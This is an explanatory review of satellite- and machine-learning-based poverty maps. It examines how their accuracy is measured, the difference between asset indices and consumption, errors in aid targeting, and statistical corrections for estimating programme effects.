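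Predicting wealth in a later year is easier than predicting change, because much of the ranking stays the same. Chi and colleagues compared successive DHS surveys in 33 countries and found that the earlier survey's regional averages typically explained 81% of the variation in the later one's. A model tested on a later year should therefore have to predict it better than the earlier survey does. *KidSat* (2024), a benchmark for severe child deprivation, includes a test in which models train on surveys up to 2019 and predict deprivation in 2020 to 2022. A model could still score well on this test mostly because places stayed as deprived as they were before.

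Old data can be badly wrong about absolute levels of wealth, though. When the Tempov team used the earlier census as a prediction of the later one, the R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. A negative R² is possible even if the ranking of villages stays the same. By the formula given earlier, the old census would score −0.71 if every village's wealth had risen by 1.3 standard deviations.

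The team has also published a map of estimated wealth changes across Africa between 2015 and 2025, made with a model trained on DHS surveys. It compared the map with national income trends in eight countries and found broad agreement. But by the team's own analysis, differences between countries account for only about a third of the variation in these changes. National figures can't test the rest, and so far Tempov's estimates of which villages gained and which fell behind have been tested directly only in Malawi and Mozambique.

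## Is the survey label the same thing as welfare?

Most accuracy figures for recent models measure agreement with an asset index, because researchers usually train and test on one. An asset index is itself a proxy for welfare, and it leaves out what people eat and spend, which is what the World Bank's poverty lines apply to in most poor countries. A map can therefore be wrong about consumption because the model misjudges assets or because assets are a poor guide to consumption. A score against assets measures only the first kind of error.

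Tan and colleagues list the outcome that each study in their review predicted. Of the 14 studies that combined several data sources, eight predicted a wealth index. Five predicted a multidimensional index, which typically counts deprivations in health, schooling and housing. The remaining study predicted consumption, which it had first estimated from assets.

The standard tests for comparing models also use assets. SustainBench scores its poverty task against a DHS asset index. So does WILDS, a collection of tests of how well models perform on unfamiliar data, which took its poverty task from Yeh and colleagues. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) reuses the SustainBench task to compare large satellite models. A team could rank first on all of these tests without predicting consumption.

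### Why researchers prefer assets

Yeh and colleagues chose assets partly because they reflect longer-run status and because DHS supplies a lot of data on them. They add that economists consider assets a less noisy measure than consumption, that development agencies already use assets to choose who gets help, and that publicly available consumption data for small areas are very rare.

How exactly the index is built also matters little. Yeh and colleagues compared theirs with a simple count of possessions, an index that left out housing quality, and separate indices for each country. The r² between these alternatives and their own index ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. This agreement is reassuring about the weights but weak evidence that the index measures welfare, because all the versions use much the same survey answers.

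Jean and colleagues found in 2016 that models also predict assets more accurately than consumption. Their asset data came from DHS and their consumption data from LSMS, so the gap might have come from differences between the surveys rather than between the outcomes. They checked this in Uganda and concluded that the difference in outcomes explained at least part of the gap.

There is a similar gap in Bangladesh. *Mapping poverty using mobile phone and satellite data* (Steele, Sundsøy and colleagues, 2017) explained 76% of the variation in the DHS wealth index but only 25% of the variation in a score for how likely a household is to be below a poverty line. The two outcomes came from surveys three years apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is very large.

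A government shouldn't measure assets instead of consumption just because assets are easier to predict. If it wants to know who can't afford enough food this year, a rough map of consumption may be more useful than an accurate map of televisions and floor materials.

### How assets and consumption come apart

Two families might have identical houses and possessions and each spend $15 a day, but one has three members and the other has eight. Consumption per person is $5.00 a day in the small family and $1.88 in the large one, so only the large one is below the $3.00 poverty line. Their asset scores are the same because the index doesn't adjust for household size.

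The asset index can also be slow to reflect hardship. After a failed harvest, a family may eat less for months while keeping its radio and metal roof. Conversely, when a government extends the electricity grid to a village, asset scores rise at once, even if nobody there has more to spend.

Some LSMS surveys record both assets and consumption, so Yeh and colleagues could measure how closely the two are related. Across six surveys in three countries, the r² between a village's asset index and the logarithm of its consumption was 0.50. They call this a fairly strong correlation and suggest that their method might also work for consumption. But even assets measured directly by a survey, with no model error, leave half the variation in consumption unexplained.

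Agreement can be much worse for individual households. *How poverty is measured impacts who gets classified* compares four common ways of measuring poverty, using data on 16,150 households in Ethiopia, Ghana and Uganda. On average, a household's position differed between rankings by a quarter of the whole distribution, compared with a third for two unrelated rankings. Averaging over a village removes some of this disagreement, so the result does not apply directly to village maps, but it is still a reason not to treat any single measure as the truth about who is poor.

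### Finding the poorest places in Sri Lanka

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* examines how well a model's predictions match assets and how well assets match consumption. It covers 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, Sri Lanka's smallest administrative units. The researchers built an asset index from the 2012 census, starting with 109 variables on housing, utilities, possessions and demography. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify divisions below a fixed cutoff on the index.

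The inputs included night lights, climate, roads, population and image features from Landsat. They also included call records from two mobile operators, so the main result isn't for satellites alone. In each of 1,000 trials, the team held out a fifth of the country's 331 larger administrative areas, with all the divisions inside them, and ranked the held-out divisions by predicted poverty. Here is how much of the asset-poorest quarter each method found when it could choose a quarter of the divisions:

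| Method | Share of the asset-poorest quarter found |
|---|---|
| Random forest with all the data | 83% |
| Single decision tree with all the data | 77% |
| Darkest divisions first | 45% |
| Random choice (expected) | 25% |
| Most crowded divisions first | 1.6% |

Random splits raised the random forest's result by 4.1 percentage points, from 82.9% to 87.0%.

The comparison is slightly biased against night lights, because the team fitted the random forest to asset data but only sorted the divisions by brightness. A model fitted to brightness might have done better, as the nearest-neighbour model did in Africa.

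The last row of the table shows that almost none of the asset-poorest divisions are crowded. All 1,925 divisions below the training cutoff are rural. Sri Lanka's cities surely have poor people too, but a model can't learn to find them from this label. Still, the model did more than separate town from country, since the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.76 within rural areas and 0.52 within urban ones.

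Finding a smaller group was harder. The model found 55% of the 100 poorest divisions when it used all the data, and 44% when it left out the phone records and image features. When the team held out one province at a time and looked for the poorest quarter of its divisions, the model found 94% of them in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province, which had been through a civil war.

Places unlike their surroundings were also harder to predict. The team measured how far each division's asset score was from the average of its eight nearest neighbours. The average error was 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. Adding features that compared each division with its neighbours barely helped. The divisions that differed most include rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so the result doesn't show how often the model fails to detect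 a poor settlement in a prosperous area.

The researchers couldn't establish whether the network that produced the image features had already been trained on asset data from the held-out areas. If it had, all the results that use those features could be too high.

The team checked the asset index itself against estimates of the share of people below the consumption poverty line in each of the 331 larger areas. Sri Lanka's statistics department and the World Bank had produced these estimates from a household spending survey and the 2012 census. The correlation between the asset and consumption rankings was 0.65. Of the 25 areas that were poorest by consumption, 17 were also among the 25 poorest by assets. Choosing 25 areas at random would identify about two, so assets are clearly informative. But a model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would still miss eight of the 25 areas poorest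 by consumption.

The rankings agreed much better at the extremes than in the middle:

| Part of the ranking | Average difference in percentile points | Expected if the rankings were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom thirds | 12.8 | 37 |
| Middle third | 28.2 | 26 |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes one of the two rankings defines the thirds.)

In the middle third, then, an area's asset rank predicted its consumption rank no better than chance. This matters a great deal for a programme that covers half the country, but little for one that targets only the very poorest areas.

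Even the figure of 17 out of 25 is uncertain. The consumption estimates are partly based on the same census as the asset index, which may make the two measures agree more than they should. The estimates also contain their own errors, which would tend to make the two measures agree less.

The paper warns against multiplying 83% by 17/25 to conclude that the model would find 56% of the places poorest by consumption. The 83% is for a quarter of the small divisions, and the 17 out of 25 is for a much smaller share of the larger areas. Even if the units matched, the answer would depend on which places each step got wrong.

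Suppose 17 of the 25 poorest areas by assets are also among the 25 poorest by consumption, and a model's list of 25 areas contains 21 of the 25 poorest by assets. That list could contain anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 25 poorest by consumption. It contains 13 if the four areas it misses are all among the poorest by consumption and the four it wrongly includes are not. It contains 21 if the reverse is true. If the model's errors are unrelated to consumption, the expected number is about 14.

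### Chaining two correlations

Correlations can't simply be multiplied either. Let M be a model's predictions, A the asset index and C consumption, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between M and A, and b the correlation between A and C. Both M and C can be split into a part that follows assets and a remainder:

M = aA + √(1 − a²) U

C = bA + √(1 − b²) V

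U is whatever the predictions contain that has nothing to do with measured assets, and V is the part of consumption that assets don't capture. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with A. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging over all villages gives the correlation between M and C. The average of A² is 1, and the products of A with U or V average to zero, which leaves

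corr(M, C) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(U, V)

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives a range of ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). The same bound limited what we could infer about wealth from a night-light score.

Yeh and colleagues' model has an r² of 0.70 with assets, and assets have an r² of 0.50 with consumption. Here a is 0.84 and b is 0.71, so ab is 0.59 and the square-root term is 0.39:

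| Correlation between U and V | Correlation of predictions with consumption | r² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the two inputs come from different surveys and different sets of countries. The ends of the range are unrealistic, since they require the model's departures from assets to correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, with the part of consumption that assets don't explain. But the range is wide enough that a good asset score can't substitute for a consumption score. In general, even a positive correlation with consumption is certain only if the two r² values add up to more than 1.

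The true correlation between predictions and consumption could easily be above 0.59. Some of a model's apparent error is noise in the asset survey, and predictions that don't reproduce that noise may be closer to the truth than the survey is. Suppose predictions, assets and consumption all reflect the same underlying welfare, their errors are unrelated, and 10% of the variance in the asset index is noise. The correlation is then 0.59/0.9, or 0.66, which gives an r² of 0.43.

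It could also be lower. For example, a model might overestimate the assets of families in crowded towns. If those families also consume less than families with the same possessions elsewhere, the model would overestimate their consumption for both reasons.

### Tests against consumption itself

The only way to find out is to test predictions against consumption. Jean and colleagues did so in 2016 and got an r² of 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.28 to 0.38 that comes from multiplying their r² for assets (0.55 to 0.75) by 0.50. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ, but there is good reason to expect a higher r², because they fitted the last step of the model to consumption itself, not to assets.

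Those scores are for whole countries, however. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, noted that the R² fell to about 0.1 when the team looked only at poorer places near the global poverty line. The Center thought the method was probably not accurate enough for policy.

*How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?* (van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2022) compares two poverty maps of Malawi made from the same 2010/11 household spending survey. The first uses small area estimation, a standard method that estimates from the survey how spending depends on characteristics also recorded in a census, then applies that relationship to the households in the census. The second replaces the 2008 census with predictors from satellite data.

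The two maps showed the same broad pattern of richer and poorer regions but gave markedly different poverty rates for some areas. Van der Weide and colleagues conclude that satellite-based maps may work well for comparing groups of areas but less well for particular small ones. A government choosing 200 villages would need reliable estimates for those small areas. The test is cleaner than most because only the source of the predictors changed. But the census-based map is also an estimate, and any mistakes in the spending survey would affect both maps.

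Some other work that appears to test consumption instead tests an estimate of it based on assets. Tennant et al. (2025), in *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa*, note that satellite methods have been less successful with consumption-based poverty than with asset indices. They therefore first estimate the consumption expected from a household's durable assets, which they call structural, and then use satellite and map data to predict local poverty rates based on that estimate. Their models explain 72–78% of the variation between clusters when trained on all the countries together, and 40–54% in countries held out from training.

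This approach is an improvement for anyone who needs a poverty line, because it gives results in units of consumption. But two families with the same assets get the same structural consumption, even if one has just lost its harvest. So the 72–78% was not measured against the consumption people reported. Huber and Mayoral's consumption map has the same limitation, because they made its training labels by converting asset scores into dollars.

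A recent study in Zambia also mainly tested its predictions against assets. In *Multimodal poverty mapping and geographic transfer allocation*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined satellite images with social media and other data and reached an R² of 0.801. The outcome was the DHS wealth index, according to Tan and colleagues' review. Jung and colleagues also simulated how the government might redistribute aid, which makes the link between wealth and consumption especially important, but the R² does not measure the strength of that link.

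A fairly simple direct test would be to train one model on assets and another on consumption, then score both against consumption in villages that neither model was trained on. LSMS surveys already record both outcomes for the same households, but few villages are available for the test, and the consumption figures for each one are noisy.

### Errors in the consumption surveys

Consumption is closer to what poverty lines measure, but it isn't easy to record. A family that buys a $28 sack of rice every four weeks spends an average of $1 a day on rice. If a surveyor asks about the past 7 days, the family will report $28, or $4 a day, in one week out of four and nothing in the other three. The average over many families is right, but any one family looks far richer or poorer than it is. Asking about the past 30 days would usually give $0.93 a day, which is much closer. But people forget small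 purchases over a month, so longer recall periods can make everyone look poorer. India's newer questionnaire mixes recall periods for this kind of reason.

Some surveys ask families to keep a diary instead. A diary depends less on memory, but it takes daily effort, and people who can't read or write need help to fill it in. Families may also record less as they get tired of it. Switching methods can therefore change the measured poverty rate even if living standards haven't changed.

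Sampling adds another error, because surveyors visit only a few households in each place: about 26 per DHS cluster in Yeh and colleagues' data and six per LSMS cluster. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

measured r² = true r² × σ_w² / (σ_w² + σ_e²)

where σ_w² is the variance of true welfare between villages and σ_e² is the variance of the survey error. Say that the variance between households within a village is twice the variance between villages. The sampling error alone then puts these limits on the score of a perfect map:

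| Households surveyed per village | σ_e² / σ_w² | Highest expected r² |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A model with a true r² of 0.70 would score 0.65 if the survey visited 26 households per village and about 0.53 if it visited six. A model could therefore seem much worse at predicting consumption than assets just because the consumption survey visited fewer households. The Uganda check matters because some of the gap between asset and consumption scores may come from this difference in sample size rather than from the images.

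The r² of 0.50 between assets and consumption is harder to correct for noise. Reporting errors probably make it too low, but measuring both in the same few households raises it. If surveyors happen to visit the richest families in a village, its assets and its consumption will both look too high.

There is direct evidence that noise in asset surveys lowers the models' scores. Yeh and colleagues compared both their predictions and the DHS surveys with census data on assets from 656 districts or similar areas in eight countries. The surveys agreed with the census only slightly better than the predictions did. At the district level, the r² between the DHS and LSMS asset indices was 0.60, lower than the 0.83 between the model's predictions and DHS. This isn't a fair comparison of surveys with satellite predictions, because LSMS has small samples and lacks a few of the asset items. But it shows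 that a household survey can be a poor reference measure for a small area.

Noise of this kind makes a map look less accurate than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can hide a map's faults. Suppose a questionnaire misses most of the food that people buy from street stalls, so that urban consumption comes out 20% too low. A model can easily recognise a city from above, so it will learn to underestimate urban consumption by the same amount. Its score will be just as high on held-out cities from the same survey, because the data there contain the same error. Only a different questionnaire, or another record of consumption, could reveal it.

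## What happens when the map is used to allocate aid or judge a programme?

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that such maps have helped to decide where social assistance goes in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. Researchers also use them to estimate whether a programme worked. The accuracy figure published with a map is usually an average for a whole country or continent. A government choosing villages needs to know how many mistakes the map makes near the cutoff for aid, and an evaluator needs to know whether the map detects the change a programme causes, but neither can work this out from a single r².

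The number of mistakes depends heavily on how many villages the government can help. Suppose that predicted and true welfare in the 5,000 villages both follow bell curves and that r² is 0.70:

| Villages the government can help | Share of the truly poorest that the map finds |
|---|---|
| 2,500 (half) | 82% |
| 1,000 (a fifth) | 68% |
| 200 (4%) | 52% |

The first row is close to the 81% that Yeh and colleagues got when they simulated a programme for the poorer half of villages. With 200 grants, the government would miss about 96 of the 200 poorest villages. Most of the villages chosen in their place would also be poor, which makes the harm smaller than it sounds. The average chosen village would be 1.8 standard deviations below the national average, compared with 2.2 with a perfect map.

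### Errors in towns and in the countryside

Bell curves don't show who gets missed. Aiken and her co-authors looked for differences between urban and rural places in ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they fitted a ridge regression to ready-made image features from a random 75% of places and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The reference measure was an asset index in eight countries, consumption in India and income in the United States.

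They then simulated programmes for the poorest fifth of places. These are the ranges across the ten countries:

| | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and surveyed ranks | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

In every country, the rank correlation was clearly lower within urban places, rural places or both than across the whole country. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside, as it does with night lights, so a city government trying to find its poorest neighbourhoods shouldn't rely on the national score.

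Two errors affect how aid is divided between town and country, in opposite directions. The first is shrinkage, which pulls every prediction toward the middle. Rural places are poorer on average, so shrinkage makes them look richer than they are, and they lose aid. The second error comes from the model's reliance on buildings and roads. A poor neighbourhood in a built-up area can look prosperous from above, so the map misses some of the urban poor.

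Shrinkage mattered more in eight of the countries, where rural places received 1 to 5 percentage points less aid than they would have under an allocation based on the survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, they received 2 to 3 points more. To check whether any inaccurate measure would have the same effect, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the surveyed wealth until it was as inaccurate as the predictions. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise shifted aid away from rural places, so the pattern there must come from the images.

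Even separate average errors for town and country aren't enough to show whether rural places will receive too little aid. In Nigeria, rural places were ranked as slightly too poor on average, yet they still received too little. Who gets aid from a programme for the poorest fifth depends on the errors near its cutoff, which can differ from those in the rest of the ranking.

The team tried two remedies. One shifted the urban and rural predictions so that each group had the right average. This often brought the allocation closer to the survey-based one, but it always moved aid toward rural places, which made the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States. The other gave urban and rural places separate cutoffs, set from the training data, and worked well in all ten countries. Both remedies required a reliable record of which places were urban. When the team predicted this from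 the images instead, neither helped much. Neither remedy changes how places within a town rank against each other, so a programme could send the right amount of aid to cities and still choose the wrong neighbourhoods.

### Maps tested against a known answer

Those simulations used household surveys as the reference measure, and a survey of a small area is noisy. Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023), in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by treating a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as if it were a census, which gave them an exact poverty rate for each municipality. They drew 500 smaller samples from the data, made poverty maps from each sample by several methods, and compared every map with the exact rates.

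Their machine-learning method was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its results depended mostly on the input data. With census summaries, it rivalled traditional small area estimation, which needs census records for individual households. With only public geographic data, it performed poorly and didn't beat the traditional methods in simulated targeting. World Bank (2022) slides report the same kind of test across 1,865 municipalities, in which only the raw survey estimates were noisier than the geographic version.

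The journal version, *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning* (Corral, Henderson and Segovia, 2025), is more critical of machine learning. Given the same inputs, machine learning produced more biased poverty rates than the traditional methods did, particularly for the poorest areas, where bias does the most damage to an aid programme.

The Mexican data also show a weakness in how researchers usually check their maps. A team that scores its map against noisy survey estimates rewards agreement with the survey's mistakes. The raw survey estimates were the noisiest in the Mexican test, yet they would get a perfect score against themselves. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* adds that the usual scores ignore systematic over- or underestimation. This is true of r² but not of R².

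The test may understate how well satellite maps can work. It used ready-made geographic data for whole municipalities, and a network trained on sharp images might do better. The traditional method also had a perfectly up-to-date census, which few poor countries have. Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery* that combining a survey with satellite data can improve on existing estimates when the census is old or poverty is changing quickly.

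### A range for each prediction

A government could make better use of a map if it knew which predictions to trust. *Beyond Point Predictions*, published in August 2026, gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The model predicts an asset index that runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them. Its R² is 0.75, near the top of published results, but half of its ranges are wider than 28.7 points. Around the average score, a range of that width runs from 18 to 47. Households at the low end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the high end have televisions and refrigerators.

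Other models with the same R² must have similar uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, the width of a 90% range is

2 × 1.645 × σ × √(1 − R²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the index. It is about 19 in much the same surveys, according to Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. With an R² of 0.75, the width is about 31 points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take an R² of about 0.97.

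The team produced the ranges by training its model to predict percentiles instead of averages. For the 95th percentile, the training error counts each point of underestimation 19 times as heavily as a point of overestimation, so the model learns to predict a value that the true figure exceeds only 5% of the time. For the 5th percentile, the weights are reversed. These first ranges were too narrow, and the ones meant to cover 90% of neighbourhoods covered only 79.5%.

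The team corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which widens them according to how far they miss in neighbourhoods kept out of training. With 199 of these neighbourhoods, the team would measure how far each true score lies outside its range, using a negative number if it lies inside. They would then sort the 199 results and take the 180th smallest, because 180 is 90% of 199 + 1. If that result were 4 points, they would extend every range by 4 points at both ends, so 22–40 would become 18–44. This correction raised coverage to 90.0%, but that is an average over all neighbourhoods. Coverage could be 95% in the countryside and 80% in towns, which would matter a great deal to the urban poor.

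The ranges are most useful for deciding when not to rely on the map. The team set a poverty line at 20 points on the index and allowed itself to misclassify at most 5% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 5% of those above it. A method could leave a neighbourhood undecided if the neighbourhood's range crossed the line.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classified as not poor | Other neighbourhoods classified as poor | Neighbourhoods decided |
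|---|---|---|---|
| Single predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard conformal ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Ranges adjusted separately on each side of the line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Single predictions would wrongly exclude a fifth of the poor neighbourhoods. The last method meets both limits and decides more than two-thirds of cases, because it counts as errors only predictions that put a neighbourhood on the wrong side of the line.

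The team then simulated distributing aid in 17 countries, using models trained on other countries. It sent aid directly to neighbourhoods that were clearly poor, excluded those that clearly weren't, and paid for surveys of the rest. On average, this delivered more money to each eligible neighbourhood than surveying everywhere, dividing the money equally or using standard conformal ranges. Most of the surveys were in towns and on their outskirts, where the map's predictions were least certain.

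The size of the gain depends on the assumed price of a survey relative to the budget. The simulation sets both at 100 per neighbourhood, so surveying everywhere would use up all the money. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods are eligible. If the programme may leave out 5% of them, surveying the rest would leave only about 21 for each eligible neighbourhood, compared with 105 from an equal division and 421 with perfect information. With a budget ten times larger, surveying would leave about 3,800 and an equal division would give about 1,050. A programme with large grants and cheap surveys therefore needs the map much less.

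### Why a programme's effect looks too small

Different errors matter when judging a programme. In a randomised trial, some villages receive the programme and others don't, and the evaluator compares the average welfare of the two groups. Random errors in the map mostly cancel out in these averages, but shrinkage doesn't.

Shrinkage comes from training a model to minimise squared error. If half the villages with a certain appearance score 20 on a wealth index and half score 40, the best prediction for all of them is 30. The poor ones then look too rich and the rich ones too poor. A simple description of the pattern is

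Ŷ = kY + m + e

where Y is true wealth, Ŷ is the prediction, k is a number between 0 and 1, m is a constant and e is noise that averages zero. Suppose the noise also averages zero within the treated villages and within the comparison villages. Then

average Ŷ in treated villages = k × (average Y in treated villages) + m

average Ŷ in comparison villages = k × (average Y in comparison villages) + m

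Subtracting the second line from the first removes m. If the true effect is τ, what remains is kτ.

Suppose k is 0.6, m is 12, and the programme raises average wealth from 30 to 35 points. The predictions average 0.6 × 30 + 12 = 30 in the comparison villages and 0.6 × 35 + 12 = 33 in the treated ones. The evaluator reports an effect of 3 points when the true effect is 5. Adding more villages would make the estimate more precise but not bring it closer to 5.

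A model's R² gives a rough idea of k. With ideal least-squares predictions, the errors Y − Ŷ have no correlation with the predictions, so the covariance of Ŷ and Y equals the variance of Ŷ:

k = cov(Ŷ, Y) / var(Y) = var(Ŷ) / var(Y) = R²

Pettersson and colleagues trained models on African survey data, reaching an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, and found an average k of 0.79. With that k, even a very accurate map would understate a programme's effect by about a fifth.

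The loss could easily be larger, because researchers measure k by comparing richer villages with poorer ones, and a programme can raise welfare without making a village look like its richer neighbours. In Yeh and colleagues' data, images predicted changes over time far less well than differences between villages. If families spend a grant on food and school fees, the images may not change, and then the estimated effect will be zero however high the R² is.

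### A cash-transfer trial in Kenya

Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning*, measured buildings rather than using a general wealth model. They re-evaluated a trial by the charity GiveDirectly in 653 villages in rural Kenya, where only households with thatched roofs were eligible. GiveDirectly gave $1,000, about three-quarters of a year's spending, to each eligible household in 328 randomly chosen villages and nothing to households in the other 325.

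A neural network outlined every building in satellite images with pixels 30 cm wide, sharp enough to tell neighbouring houses apart. The team divided the area into squares about 100 metres across and compared squares that had similar numbers of eligible households but different numbers of grants. Each grant added 7.9 square metres of building area on average.

To turn floor space into money, the team used an Engel curve, which describes how spending on something rises with wealth. Among surveyed households that had received no grant, each extra square metre of building went with roughly $54 more in assets. Multiplying the two figures gives an effect of about $425. The team did the same with two other measures and compared them all with the trial's own household survey:

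| Measure | Estimated effect on a household's assets | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey | $556 | $485 to $626 |
| Area of buildings | $425 | $61 to $788 |
| Area of buildings with tin roofs | $985 | Not given as a number |
| Night lights | −$41 | Too wide to be useful |

(The dollars are adjusted for Kenyan prices. On that scale, each grant was worth $1,871.)

The building estimate is consistent with the survey, but its confidence interval is about five times as wide, so it would also be consistent with an effect half as large. Night lights didn't respond to the grants, even though the survey found large gains in food spending, possessions and housing.

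Tin roofs, by contrast, overstated the grants' effect on wealth. Families that received grants had more tin roofing than equally wealthy families that hadn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that families felt expected to spend the money on better roofs because their thatched ones had made them eligible. A general image model would probably use roofs along with everything else it can detect, and it would be hard to tell how much the roofs had inflated its estimate. A road-building programme would cause the same problem for any model that treats roads as a sign of wealth.

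So the team recovered the survey result under rather favourable conditions. The grants were large and randomly assigned, and people in the area tend to extend their houses instead of moving. The team knew the location of every household from a census done for the trial. It also took its Engel curve from the trial's final survey, so the images didn't replace fieldwork entirely, though the team argues that an existing survey such as LSMS could supply the curve instead. The images cost less than a cent per household, compared with $18 to $300 for a typical survey. They probably date from late 2019, more than two years after the final survey, so some of the difference between $425 and $556 could reflect real change. The method wouldn't detect the effects of a programme that improves teaching, because better lessons don't change the size of houses.

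### Three ways to correct the estimates

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small survey to measure the map's average error and then subtracts it. For a map of N villages, n of which have been surveyed, the estimated average is

(1/(N − n)) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

where f(Xᵢ) is the prediction for village i and Yᵢ is its surveyed value. The first sum covers the unsurveyed villages and the second covers the surveyed ones.

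Suppose a government surveys 200 of its 5,000 villages. The map predicts an average consumption of $3.40 a day in the other 4,800. In the surveyed villages, the map's predictions average $3.50 but measured consumption averages $3.20, so the map is $0.30 too high. The corrected national average is $3.40 − $0.30, or $3.10.

The survey alone would have given $3.20, but the map makes the estimate more precise. If consumption varies between villages with a standard deviation of $2.00, the survey's average has a standard error of 2.00/√200, or $0.14. If the map's errors have a standard deviation of $1.00, the corrected average has a standard error of about $0.07. The government would have to survey about 700 villages to get the same precision without the map. The surveyed villages must be a random sample of the villages on the map. The model must also not have trained on them, or its errors there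 will be smaller than in other villages.

To estimate a programme's effect, an evaluator makes the correction separately for treated and comparison villages. In the earlier example with k = 0.6, a survey would show that predictions are 2 points too low in treated villages and correct on average in comparison villages. Correcting the 2-point error raises the estimated effect from 3 points to 5.

Linear calibration needs no new survey. The makers of the map use data they kept out of training to estimate k and m, then reverse the shrinkage:

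corrected value = (Ŷ − m) / k

A prediction of 33 becomes (33 − 12)/0.6, or 35. Huang and colleagues' Engel curve works similarly, with building area in place of a predicted wealth score. The method assumes that shrinkage follows a straight line and that the remaining errors are unrelated to the programme. Dividing by 0.6 multiplies both the estimated effect and its noise by 1.67, so an effect that can't be distinguished from zero before the correction still can't be afterwards.

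Pettersson and colleagues also propose a correction based on Tweedie's formula, a result from the 1950s about recovering true values from noisy ones. Their version is

corrected value = (Ŷ + σ² × s(Ŷ)) / k

where σ² is the variance of the noise and s is the slope of the logarithm of the predictions' density, meaning how quickly predictions become more common as the value rises. It allows the correction to vary from place to place. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, has the same size everywhere and is unrelated to true wealth or to the programme.

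However, the published formula doesn't match the published results. It uses a separate density for treated and comparison villages, so s averages zero within each group and the extra term can't change either group's average. With k set to 1, as in the team's experiments, the formula would give the same effect as the uncorrected predictions. Yet the experiments show a large improvement, so the code must do something else. According to an appendix, the team estimated s from the training data, which might explain part of the difference.

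The sign may differ too. Suppose predictions average 30 with a variance of 75, and σ² is 25. For a village predicted at 20, σ² × s is 25 × 10/75, or 3.3. With k at 1, the formula moves the village to 23.3, closer to the average, but undoing shrinkage requires moving it further away. Subtracting the term gives 16.7, the same as linear calibration with a k of 0.75.

In a simulation with 51 different true effects, the methods performed as follows. A slope of 1 means that the estimates rise one for one with the true effects.

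| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Training with a penalty for shrinkage | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with new data for 10% of places | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The predictions had an R² of about 0.5, so the uncorrected slope of 0.535 is close to what the formula for k suggests. Linear calibration did almost as well as Tweedie's correction and is much simpler. But the simulated images depended only on each place's wealth, so a programme could change them only by changing wealth. This made both methods' main assumption true by design and ruled out cases like the Kenyan tin roofs.

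In a test on real data, the team compared African villages in districts with Chinese or World Bank projects to villages elsewhere, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. They checked whether the predictions gave the same differences as the DHS surveys. The slope was 0.958 without correction, 0.981 with prediction-powered inference and 0.998 with Tweedie's correction. With enough new survey data, prediction-powered inference had smaller errors than Tweedie's correction.

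These differences are mostly not effects of aid. Districts with Chinese health projects were 19.7 points wealthier than others in the survey data, which is more than one standard deviation of the index. Health projects can't plausibly have caused a gap that large in three to eight years, so funders probably chose richer districts. The test shows that the predictions reproduce wealth gaps between places, which is much easier than detecting what a programme changed.

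### Using a correction in another place or year

A correction fitted in one country can fail in the next because k and m can both change. Suppose a team estimates k as 0.6 and uses it where the true k is 0.4. A 5-point effect appears as 2 points in the predictions, and dividing by 0.6 raises it only to 3.3. If the true k is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 6.7. k can also change over time. If metal roofs become cheap enough for poor families, a model that relies on roofs will separate rich villages from poor ones less well, and k will fall.

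A change in m does not affect a comparison of treated and untreated villages in the same year, because m cancels out. It does affect a comparison between years or an estimate of a national average. Suppose the map that was $0.30 too high is used in a neighbouring country, where it is $0.20 too low. A true average of $3.10 would appear as $2.90, and subtracting the old $0.30 error would lower it further to $2.60.

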